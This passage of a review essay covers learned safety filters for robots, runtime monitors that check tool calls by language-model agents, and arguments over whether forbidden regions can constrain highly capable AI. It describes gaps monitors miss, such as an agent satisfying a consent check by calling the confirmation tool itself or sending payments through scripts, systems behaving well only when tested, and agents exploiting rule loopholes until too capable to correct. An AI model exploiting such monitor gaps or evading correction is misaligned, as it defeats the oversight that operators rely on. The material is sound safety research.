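The same filter also prevented a spill from green and purple Skittles bags and from a red one on a black tablecloth, although its data contained only red bags on a wooden table. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. With one of these, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the world model could not predict how they would move.

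### When the world model is wrong

One fix is to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe. UNISafe, a filter by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), trains several prediction networks and measures how much their predictions differ. The predictions should be similar where data are plentiful, so a large difference suggests that the robot has reached a state the data do not cover. The filter then counts that state as a failure, even if it doesn't look dangerous.

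Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) showed this by adding a slippery zone where the steering car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks still agreed inside the zone, so UNISafe raised no alarm and the car hit an obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold when its value function is inconsistent with its own training target. It also failed, because a value function learned from a wrong model can be consistent with that model.

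Cao and Bansal measure the error directly instead. One step after each prediction ẑ, the robot has a new image, and the encoder gives the latent state z that the model should have predicted. The error is the distance between the two:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖.

The filter uses recent errors to choose a radius q, and then takes the lowest value of V within that distance of its next prediction:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

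Suppose V is 0.4 at the predicted state and falls by up to 0.2 for each unit of distance. If recent errors give a radius of 0.5, V̄ is 0.3, and a filter with a threshold of 0.15 allows the action. If the car enters a slippery zone and the radius grows to 2, V̄ falls to zero and the filter intervenes.

A method called adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. It keeps a number αₜ, and uses the radius that would have covered a share 1 − αₜ of past errors. After each step it applies the update

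αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it did not. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Each error outside the radius lowers αₜ by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each error inside raises αₜ by 0.01. The two balance when one error in five falls outside. A separate upper limit keeps the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing real. The filter starts at this limit, so it is most cautious before it has any evidence, unlike the shield of Brorholt and colleagues, which protects the agent least at the start.

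In the car test, the prediction error rose sharply at the edge of the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In 480 runs, the arm replayed recorded throws, half of which had originally missed. The filters had to prevent the misses without spoiling the good throws. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the misses. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe still prevented many, while ACoFi and the original latent filter mostly failed. When the images arrived ten steps late, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many misses as the best of the others.

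In a simulated task with changed timing or delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stopped the robot from finishing, because it repeatedly classified the robot's state as unfamiliar and switched to the backup policy until the arm stalled. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, so they need independent confirmation. They do show that disagreement between networks can miss a change that observed error detects.

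The accompanying guarantee is weak. It limits how often a prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the simulation's settings, and for a new run that resembles the calibration runs, the theorem states that with probability at least 95 per cent the share of such steps is no more than

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T,

where T is the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, this allows errors outside the radius on 47 per cent of them. The method also reacts only to errors that have already happened. If the first surprise is the spill itself, the filter learns of it too late.

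### How much pessimism is plausible?

A filter can also prepare for disturbances. The reachability calculation for a car with uncertain brakes assumed an opponent who chose the worst disturbance within known limits. A latent state has no such physical limits, because nobody can say how a gust of wind or a patch of oil would change its thousand numbers.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, restrict the opponent in two ways. The next latent states it selects must have a distribution close to the world model's prediction, and they must look like states from the training data. Seo and Bajcsy use held-out recordings to set how strict each restriction is. The filter then learns to keep the robot safe against the worst imagined future that satisfies both restrictions.

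Seo and Bajcsy tested this on a car whose steering controls randomly reversed left and right. An ordinary latent filter classified 13.0 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.6 per cent for the robust one. However, the robust filter classified 3.7 per cent of the safe states as unsafe, compared with 0.6 per cent for the ordinary one. When they removed the second restriction, the robust filter's 3.7 per cent rose to 38.1 per cent, because the opponent could then cause imagined crashes that the car could not really have.

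The effect was greater in a simulated task where a robot arm tilted one block to slide another onto a third. The sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness varied from run to run, and the robot could not measure them. The table gives results for one task policy over 2,000 runs with each filter.

| Filter | Task completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 45% | 54% |
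| Robust, both restrictions | 73% | 19% |
| Robust, without the second restriction | 0% | 43% |

The ordinary filter gave no protection here because it averages over possible futures, and the average future was safe. Unrestricted pessimism was no better, because the robot never completed the task and 43 per cent of runs still failed.

Seo and Bajcsy repeated the experiment with fixed weight, friction and bounciness. The robust filter still failed less often, in 18 per cent of runs compared with 39 per cent for the ordinary one. The remaining uncertainty came from the images, which do not show the exact angle of a block, and from errors in the world model. They report that the failure rate of a real arm sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate fell from 44 to 13 per cent. They caution that their two restrictions only approximate what is physically possible, and that the opponent cannot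 produce outcomes that the world model has never learned to represent.

### What the filter cannot tell apart

Some errors arise before any prediction is made, because the encoder discards information that the filter needs. If the encoder maps a safe scene and a dangerous one to the same latent state, any filter that uses this state must treat them alike. When an action is harmless in the first scene but dangerous in the second, the filter must either allow it in both or block it in both.

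*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) divides latent states and actions into cells of similar cases and measures the overlap, which is the share of safe examples that are in a cell with at least one dangerous example. If 400 of 1,000 safe examples are in such cells, the overlap is 40 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell can then refuse every dangerous example only by also refusing at least those 400 safe ones. A filter that distinguishes cases within a cell may do better, so the overlap is a way to compare encoders, not a limit on all filters.

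Mootz and colleagues ran their test with a simulated ball that had to roll through a maze to a goal. The ball's position and speed were available directly, but a block in its way appeared only in the camera image. They compared three ways to use safety labels in training. In the first, the labels trained only a classifier that used the finished world model's latent state. In the second, the labels also helped train the world model. In the third, they trained a separate encoder, and the world model stayed unchanged.

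To make the comparison fair, each filter was adjusted to accept about 2 per cent of dangerous actions. This adjustment, called conformal calibration, uses dangerous examples left out of training. Each filter gives every action a danger score and refuses those at or above a threshold. With 598 examples and a limit of 2 per cent, the threshold is the 11th lowest score among the examples. A new dangerous action, drawn in the same way as the examples, then has at most a 2 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold and being accepted.

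| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions involving the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of episodes ended against a wall and 11 per cent against the block. The filter with the separate encoder cut these figures to 6 and 1 per cent. The ball hit walls even less with the other two filters, because they often stopped it altogether.

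The fourth column shows that the first filter accepted 15 per cent of the actions whose danger depended on the block, even though it met its 2 per cent limit over all dangerous actions, most of which did not involve that dependence. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the cause with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The first filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The images showed the block, but the world model's encoder had learned to predict its own next latent state, which it could do without recording the block.

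A separate encoder can recover information that the first one discarded, but not information that the camera never recorded. No encoder can determine from a single picture how much oil is on a spatula or what is inside an opaque container. In such cases the robot needs another sensor, or a history of images from which to infer the missing information. A shield that tracks every state the agent might be in can handle hidden information safely, but it needs a written model of which states can follow which. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other robots.

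### Choosing the failure at run time

A latent safety filter learns to avoid one kind of failure, and a new rule normally requires computing V again. This is inconvenient for a household robot whose owner wants objects kept off one part of a table today and another part tomorrow.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot a picture of what to avoid. It encodes the picture as a latent state z_c and measures the cosine similarity between z_c and the robot's current latent state. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Any state whose similarity to z_c exceeds a chosen threshold counts as a failure. Similarity between the world model's own latent states did not match human judgements well enough, so another network converts the latent states before they are compared, emphasising the features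 relevant to failure.

During training, the program picks random images from its data and treats each one as the failure to avoid. It learns a value V(z; z_c) that depends on both the current scene z and the forbidden scene z_c, so the user can change the rule without retraining. Agrawal and colleagues tested a filter based on this value with a simulated car and a real arm sweeping objects across a table, and found that it performed about as well as one trained for a single rule.

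The threshold again comes from conformal calibration. A user supplies pairs of images that should count as the same failure. With 99 such pairs and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the program uses the 95th-highest similarity as the threshold. A new pair of the same kind then has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing the similarity test. This guarantee covers recognizing a failure but not predicting one. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to V, assuming that its errors are small.

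A picture can also be ambiguous. An image of a cup lying in a puddle could mean that the robot must not spill, must not tip cups over, or must keep cups away from that corner of the table. Which meaning the robot follows depends on how the network that measures similarity was trained, and the user may find out only by watching the robot.

### What "safe" means when everything is learned

The water tank's shield came with a proof that depended only on assumptions an engineer could check. A positive value from a latent safety filter is weaker evidence that a state is safe. It means that a network estimates the robot could act in some way that avoids failure, based on a learned model's predictions of what would happen and a learned classifier's labels for which states are failures.

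That claim can be wrong if the encoder merges different scenes, the classifier mislabels them, the world model predicts the wrong motion, or V is a poor solution to its equation. Nakamura and colleagues state that their filter lacks formal assurances for these reasons. They say even a perfect solution would guarantee only that the robot does as well as it can at avoiding failure in its own representation of the world.

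Conformal calibration gives some of the assurance of a proof, but each result covers only part of the system. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate the recognition of failures, and Cao and Bansal calibrate prediction errors. The theorem of Mootz and colleagues comes closest to a guarantee for the whole filter. It assumes that braking always keeps the ball safe. Under that assumption, a proposed action has at most a 2 per cent chance of taking the ball from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. That limit applies to each action separately, so if a planner proposes ten dangerous actions during a run, the chance that the filter accepts at least one could be as high as 20 per cent.

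All three results also assume that the robot will meet conditions like those in the calibration data. Using the filter can break this assumption. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions, but a planner chooses actions for a purpose. Cao and Bansal note that recordings made without a filter may lack the recovery manoeuvres it would produce.

Calling a learned filter "safe" should therefore be read as a claim about its measured failure rate under conditions similar to the tests. Such a filter can be very useful when the alternative is no filter, as with the bag of sweets, but it is a poor substitute for a rule that somebody can write down. A robot's designer can use the methods of earlier sections to limit its joint speeds and keep it away from people, and use a learned filter only to prevent spills. The designer must still check the written rules and the learned filter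 together, because they can conflict like the separate shields for the 7-litre tank.

### Finished policies and policies that are still learning

Nearly all of this evidence concerns policies that had finished learning. Nakamura and colleagues tested their filter on trained policies and a human operator; Cao and Bansal, and Seo and Bajcsy, used trained policies and replayed recordings; and Mootz and colleagues used a fixed planner. Only two groups protected agents during learning. The method of Saunders and colleagues needed a person at the start, and that of Shperberg and colleagues needed each catastrophe to happen once.

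A latent filter that works with a finished policy may not protect an agent that is still learning. A finished policy tends to revisit the same states, so designers can collect data about them. But a learner tries new actions, so its filter would have to be most reliable in the states with the least data. Reward may also draw the learner towards states that the filter misclassifies as safe, as happened in the Atari games.

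Each filter learned from failures that took place before it existed. The sweets experiment used 150 deliberate spills, the tomato experiment 150 failed throws, and Cao and Bansal's simulated task 1,286 failed runs. This is acceptable for sweets and tomatoes, but if a failure must not happen even once, the examples have to come from a simulator or from staged accidents with harmless substitutes. A substitute would probably have to match the real thing closely, since a slightly stiffer M&M's bag was enough to make the filter fail.

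## Can unsafe regions be defined for agents that act through software?

Designers can go back to written rules for software agents, because these agents' actions arrive as text that a program can read exactly, whereas a camera gives no direct measure of a spill. The agents discussed here run on large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as functions that search a database, delete a file or send money. The model acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments, for example pay(customer = Ana, amount = 40). Other software runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. A monitor between the model and this software can check each call before it runs, as a post-shield does.

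### What the state contains

Few calls are dangerous in every state. Deleting a file matters much more if there is no backup, and sending an email is riskier if the agent has just read confidential records that it might pass on. The state therefore has to include the files that exist, the permissions and accounts the agent can use, the data it has already read and the calls it has already made.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) defines such a state in three parts. The first is the history of every call, result and message so far. The second is a table of facts carried forward, such as who the customer is or which document a piece of text came from. The third is a set of counters, such as the number of calls to each tool. Rules refer to the state through yes-or-no tests, which serve the same purpose as the labels in earlier sections.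 A test can check whether an argument matches a pattern, whether the caller holds a permission or whether one agent is reading data that another wrote.

Unsafe regions can then be defined in the usual way. If an agent may refund at most $500 per session and w is the total refunded so far, the failure set contains every state with w > 500. Two $300 refunds would bring the session into this set, although one would not.

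The history leaves out facts that exist only in the tools' databases, such as who owns an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor, Agent-C, that reads these facts through functions that the tools' developers supply. One function takes an order number and returns the customer it belongs to. The functions can read the data but not change it.

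### From a sentence to a blocked call

Take the rule "no payment before the customer's identity has been checked". Let p mean that the agent calls the payment tool, and v that an identity check has returned "verified". In temporal logic, the rule is

¬p W v,

where W, "weak until", means that p must stay false until v holds, and for ever if v never holds. The ordinary "until" would be too strong, because it would oblige the agent to check the identity of every customer, including those who never ask for a payment.

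The automaton for this rule has three states: unchecked, checked and violated. It starts in "unchecked" and moves to "checked" when a check succeeds. A payment in "unchecked" would move it permanently to "violated". Before each call runs, the monitor computes the state that would result and blocks the call if that state is "violated".

| Step | Call | State before | Monitor | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
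| 1 | Look up the order | unchecked | allows | unchecked |
| 2 | Pay $40 | unchecked | blocks | unchecked |
| 3 | Check identity, wrong postcode | unchecked | allows | unchecked |
| 4 | Check identity, verified | unchecked | allows | checked |
| 5 | Pay $40 | checked | allows | checked |

The monitor can always block a payment without breaking a rule, so it doesn't have to look ahead, and the unsafe set is no larger than the failure set. A braking car's filter does have to look ahead, because the car keeps moving whichever commands the filter blocks.

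The automaton has a flaw, however. Once Ana has passed the check, it also allows a payment from Ben's account. The rule has to connect the two calls through the customer's name, and in Agent-C's language it could read:

Before(pay(customer = c), True, f: check_identity(customer = d), c == d && output(f) == "verified").

This means that a payment for customer c at step t is allowed only if a check of the same customer returned "verified" at an earlier step t′. The monitor can enforce this rule with a separate automaton for each customer or, more simply, with a list of the customers who have passed the check.

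The English sentence also doesn't specify how long a check lasts. If the check should expire when the customer logs out, the designer has to add a transition from "checked" back to "unchecked".

### Five ways to build the monitor

The simplest design is a list of rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the main example in *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The conditions test the situation at the moment of the call, so to express the payment rule, somebody would have to program a test that looks up whether a check took place.

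Organisations usually already have their rules in long documents. ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), built mainly for agents that use websites, uses the language model GPT-4o to extract rules from such documents and translate them into temporal logic. Because some extracted rules may be wrong or unimportant, ShieldAgent learns a weight for each one from real or simulated data. It then compares the probabilities of acting and not acting, each proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules obeyed. If a payment breaks one rule of weight 2 and no other rule applies, the probabilities are 12 per cent for acting and 88 per cent for not acting, so ShieldAgent blocks the payment. With a weight of 0.1, they are 47.5 and 52.5 per cent, and a monitor that tolerates a difference of 10 percentage points would allow the payment even though it breaks the rule.

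Agent-C treats its rules as absolute and enforces them while the model is writing. When the model finishes a call, a solver checks whether the history including that call can still satisfy every rule. If it cannot, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model continue from there. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully expose, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole output and asks again. After a set number of failures, it records an error message that the model can read at its next attempt.

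ProbGuard, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, intervenes before a violation is imminent. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and mark some combinations as unsafe. The program then counts how often each combination follows another in recorded runs. It estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

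(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + k),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of moves from i to anywhere, and k is the number of moves from i that are possible at all. Adding 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because nobody has seen it. If the robot left a state 30 times and never for the unsafe one, and four moves were possible, the estimate is 1/34, or about 3 per cent. ProbGuard uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the rest of the run stays safe, and intervenes when it falls below a threshold.

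A different problem is that an agent may keep repeating a blocked call because nothing tells it what to do instead. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with a monitor that turns a company's manual into a graph recording which requirements are still outstanding. At each point, the graph marks the tools that would break a rule and those that would bring the task closer to completion. If an agent tries to book a trip before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check, with its arguments filled in. It also stops the agent from ending the task while a requirement is outstanding, up to a limit on the number of calls. When it has access to the token probabilities, MENTOR can also set those of forbidden tool names to zero and raise those of useful ones.

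| System | What it treats as the state | Who writes the rules | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The current event and situation | Users, who may approve rules drafted by a language model | It stops the agent, asks the user, makes the model reconsider or substitutes an action |
| ShieldAgent | Past interactions and the current observation | A language model, from policy documents, with optional expert review | It labels the action unsafe and explains which rules it breaks |
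| Agent-C | All past calls and results, and data held by the tools | Developers, possibly from a language model's draft | It has the model write a different call |
| ProbGuard | A few yes-or-no facts | Experts, who define the unsafe states | It stops the agent or warns it in advance |
| MENTOR | Outstanding requirements and the call's arguments | A group of language models, from a manual | It blocks the call and suggests another |

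### Safety and task success

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Its retail part has 115 tasks, and the researchers added 17 in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the shop's policy. The next table shows the retail results for the open model Qwen3-32B and the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. DynaGuard is a separate language model that judges each call against the written policy.

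| Model and monitor | Obeyed the rules | Completed the task | Did harm in a hostile task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |

A task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules, so some of the gain in the third column follows from the gain in the second. On the 50 airline tasks, however, Qwen3-32B completed fewer with Agent-C (35.8 per cent) than with AgentSpec (38.7 per cent). Agent-C also lengthened the average task with this model from 333 to 480 seconds.

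The trade-off between safety and task completion was steeper for ProbGuard, which was tested on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, using tasks from SafeAgentBench. Without a monitor, the robot behaved unsafely in 40.6 per cent of tasks and completed 59.4 per cent. When ProbGuard stopped the robot each time the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9, unsafe behaviour dropped to 2.6 per cent, but the robot completed only 10.4 per cent of tasks. When ProbGuard instead added a warning to the model's instructions, the robot behaved unsafely in 14.1 per cent of tasks and completed 47.7 per cent. A warning therefore preserves most of the robot's usefulness, but the model can ignore it.

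Each of ProbGuard's models was built from 30 recorded runs. ProbGuard's own analysis requires between 185 and 100,000 runs, depending on the domain and the type of guarantee, so the measured reduction carries no statistical guarantee. ProbGuard was also tested on a driving simulator, but neither test involved software tools of the kind the payment rule covers.

Anand and colleagues evaluate MENTOR mainly by the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. On 47 office operations tasks, the open model Gemma 4 scored 51 per cent without a monitor, 62 per cent with AgentSpec and 72 per cent with MENTOR's written advice. Each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so MENTOR's lead over AgentSpec on these tasks could be chance. The gap was wider on 57 retail tasks, where Gemma 4 scored 19 per cent with AgentSpec and 40 per cent with MENTOR. With DynaGuard, the office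 operations score was 28 per cent, well below the score without a monitor. Anand and colleagues attribute the rival methods' weaker results largely to agents repeating blocked calls.

### What Agent-C's 100 per cent means

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the calls so far comply with the formal rules, any call that Agent-C lets through also complies, whichever language model is used. Agent-C should therefore score 100 per cent, provided that the scoring applies no stricter rules than Agent-C enforces. The researchers themselves translated the benchmark's policy documents into the formal rules, so the score measures compliance with their translation.

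One of their formal rules is looser than the policy it translates. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". The formal rule accepts the original method or any method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so another rule or the refund tool itself has to catch those errors.

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the policy documents. One rule covers the tool that displays a customer's details. The researchers' version lets the agent request details only for the customer who passed the identity check. Claude's version, as printed in the paper's appendix, requires only that some identity check succeeded, so Ana could identify herself and then ask for Ben's details.

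Kamath and colleagues call both versions correct. In their test with the smallest Qwen3 model, the machine-written rules gave the same results as their own, with 100 per cent conformance and 42.1 per cent of tasks completed. But the test used only the ordinary retail tasks, in which customers have little reason to ask about anyone else. The hostile tasks would have tested the missing condition better.

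Agent-C also does not verify the customer's consent. The policy requires the customer's explicit approval before the agent changes an order, but Agent-C checks only for an earlier call to a tool named action_confirmed. The agent makes that call itself, so the check can pass even if the customer never approved the change.

### Errors in translation

Other systems that use language models to write rules have the same difficulty. Wang, Poskitt and Sun found that machine-written AgentSpec rules for household robots missed 29 per cent of hazards, though 96 per cent of the cases they flagged were real hazards. On its developers' own benchmark, ShieldAgent identified 90.1 per cent of violated rules and raised false alarms in 4.8 per cent of cases.

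MENTOR checks for such errors before the monitor goes into use. One language model translates the manual into rules, and a second invents sequences of calls and judges whether each complies with the manual. A conventional program lists the cases where the rules and the judgements disagree, and the first model must then revise the rules or contest the judgement. A third model settles any remaining disputes. Agreement is some evidence that the translation is right, but Anand and colleagues stress that it is not proof. If the models misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the comparison will miss the error. The procedure also depends on strong models, and compliance fell when the researchers used weaker ones.

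Test sets can contain the same type of mistake. Anand and colleagues left the SOP-Bench benchmark out of their main results because its scoring program does not check the arguments of tool calls. The program would give a payment to the wrong account the same score as a payment to the right one.

### Effects that the monitor cannot observe

A monitor checks calls, but a call may do more than its name suggests. Suppose the agent runs a script that sends a payment. The monitor records only that a script ran, so the automaton stays in "unchecked" after money has left the account. This makes the coarse model an unsound abstraction. The designer could forbid scripts, restrict what they can reach, or place a second monitor at the bank's interface.

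Other people and programs also change the data. Agent-C reads the tools' databases before it approves a call, but Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process alters them. If an employee transfers an order to a new owner just after Agent-C looks up the previous owner, Agent-C can approve a refund based on outdated information.

Some results are ordinary prose, which a rule cannot test directly. MENTOR uses another language model to convert them into fixed labels, such as "under 500 km", and a wrong label leads to a wrong decision even if the rules are sound. MENTOR also controls only tool calls, not what the agent writes to people, so an agent that had permission to look up an address can still give it to the wrong person.

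### Planning ahead without a model

Unlike the payment rule, rules that create duties require lookahead. Suppose a shop requires its agent to send a replacement whenever it cancels an order, but forbids it to send anything until a stock check has shown that the item is available. If the agent cancels an order before checking stock and the replacement is sold out, it cannot fulfil its duty.

Agent-C would allow the cancellation. Its solver accepts a call if at least one continuation obeys the rules, and that continuation can be one where the later stock check succeeds. If the item is sold out, the session ends in an error state, which the theorem about complete runs does not cover. A shield built from a game like the one for the water tank would have to allow for the worst result, so it would block the cancellation until the agent had checked the stock.

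But worst-case reasoning is often too strict for software. An airline's system could reject every booking, so if a rule requires that a booking eventually succeeds, no first move is safe in the worst case. In MENTOR's graph, the environment determines the result of each call, but Anand and colleagues consider a call safe if the agent could still finish in some compliant way afterward. This does not guarantee that the agent will finish.

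A better compromise would need a model of how tools respond, comparable to the flow rates of the tank. MENTOR's graph shows which results would be relevant to the rules, but not how likely they are. ProbGuard estimates probabilities, but from the past behaviour of one agent in its environment. These estimates may no longer apply after the developer changes the language model.

### Deployed agents and agents in training

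Most of this work guards deployed agents. The language models in these tests had already been trained, and the monitors affected only what the models read or wrote during a task. The results do not show how a model would develop if a monitor blocked its calls during reinforcement learning, or whether it would come to depend on the monitor as some of the simulated spacecraft did. Protection during training also matters, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents in 2026 in which agents under test or in training acted outside their intended scope.

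Training would also expose gaps in the rules more thoroughly. A deployed agent may never exploit a gap like the missing condition in the machine-written rule about customer details, but a learner rewarded for completed requests can find it by trial and error and then exploit it repeatedly, much as the Atari agents found situations that their classifier misjudged. ProbGuard would have a further problem because a learner's behaviour changes throughout training, while ProbGuard relies on runs recorded before deployment and does not update them during operation.

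## Could forbidden regions make a highly capable agent safe?

A simple learner finds gaps in its rules by trial and error, but a more capable agent could find them by planning, including gaps that no designer had thought of. Researchers disagree about whether a forbidden region could still make such an agent safe. Some hope to define the region over a model of the world good enough for a program to prove that the agent stays out. Others expect a strong optimiser to find any harmful states the region leaves out.

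### The case for a proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that safety-critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They propose that such a system should come with a quantitative guarantee, which needs three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
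- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The water tank's shield has all three on a small scale, in its flow rates, its four-part rule and the procedure that computes the winning region.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing too weak for this purpose. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Testing also relies on later conditions resembling the tests, and a system that could recognise a test might behave well only while being tested.

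"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through trained black-box simulators, to models verified against the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for a person to check. The tank's shield would rank high for its verifier, but its specification covers only one simple device. A latent safety filter can deal with spilled sweets, but it relies on a black-box simulator, and the evidence for it is mostly test results. A guarantee for a highly capable agent would need a proof like the shield's that covers as broad a range of hazards as the filter can handle.

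If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of entering an unsafe region at each step, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. If the chance at each step is one in a thousand, that falls to 37 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an agent for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period means fewer steps to verify.

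Critics might say that the world is too complex for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last reply is weaker than the others because a dangerous agent has to predict the results of one plan, whereas the verifier's model has to cover every plan the agent might choose, and people have to be able to trust it.

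People are especially hard to model. The paper suggests giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them, much as the tank's shield allows for any outflow up to 1 litre per second. As with the tank, this makes the agent more cautious than it may need to be. If the model includes every possible response to a message, the verifier can hardly prove any message harmless.

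### Would a few features be enough?

David Dalrymple's "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis", which *Safety first* quotes, is that a limited set of features is enough to rule out a catastrophe, without specifying everything people value. Each feature must be understandable to people, and its value, zero or less, describes a whole run of the world model. According to the hypothesis, keeping all the features near zero is feasible and would make human survival very likely.

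Such features resemble margin functions. For the server room, a suitable feature would be the lowest value of min{0, 30 − T} during the run, where T is the temperature. It is 0 if the room never exceeds 30 degrees and −1 if it peaks at 31. Dalrymple compares this to protecting an audience's hearing, which someone who knows nothing about music can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

To prevent catastrophes in general, Dalrymple hopes to use boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. An agent that had to preserve these boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics, but it probably could not cure their cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. Features like these are therefore meant to prevent disaster while people work on a better solution. *Safety first*, which Dalrymple did not review, cautions that relying on them for decades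 could be risky.

The hypothesis remains unproven. A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite set of rules could ensure humanity's survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has made an argument that supports this doubt.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, inventing a drug that is not on the list, and paying humans to administer heroin. The programmers widen the penalty each time, and eventually the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish. It later thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, but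 by then it is too capable for anyone to correct.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why banning a behaviour tends to lead to a similar one. The agent probably chose the banned behaviour because it scored highly, and behaviour that closely resembles it is likely to score highly too. The agent can find this behaviour just by looking for the best remaining option, without looking for loopholes.

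According to Arbital, the argument has three conditions. The agent must search for actions that serve its goal. The possible actions must be too rich for the designers to be sure they have ruled out every action similar to the banned one. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them plays the same role.

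### A worked example

Suppose a software agent has to free space on a disk and earns 1 point for every gigabyte. It has five plans:

| Plan | Reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copies of the research files | 90 | The files are lost |
| Overwrite those files with blank ones | 89 | The files are lost |
| Move them to a folder that the system empties every night | 88 | The files are lost |
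| Put them on a public website and delete the local copies | 85 | Confidential data become public |
| Compress old logs | 40 | None |

Without any rules, the agent deletes the files. If the designer forbids it to delete files that have no other copy, it overwrites them. If the designer forbids that too, it moves them to the folder that empties overnight. After a third rule it publishes them, and it compresses the logs only after a fourth.

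Let H be the set of harmful plans, B the set of blocked plans and R the reward. The gap, H ∖ B, contains the harmful plans that the rules still allow. If the rules block none of the harmless plans, an agent that maximises reward will do harm when

max of R over H ∖ B > max of R over the harmless plans.

After the first three rules, the left side is 85 and the right side is 40. After the fourth, the gap is empty.

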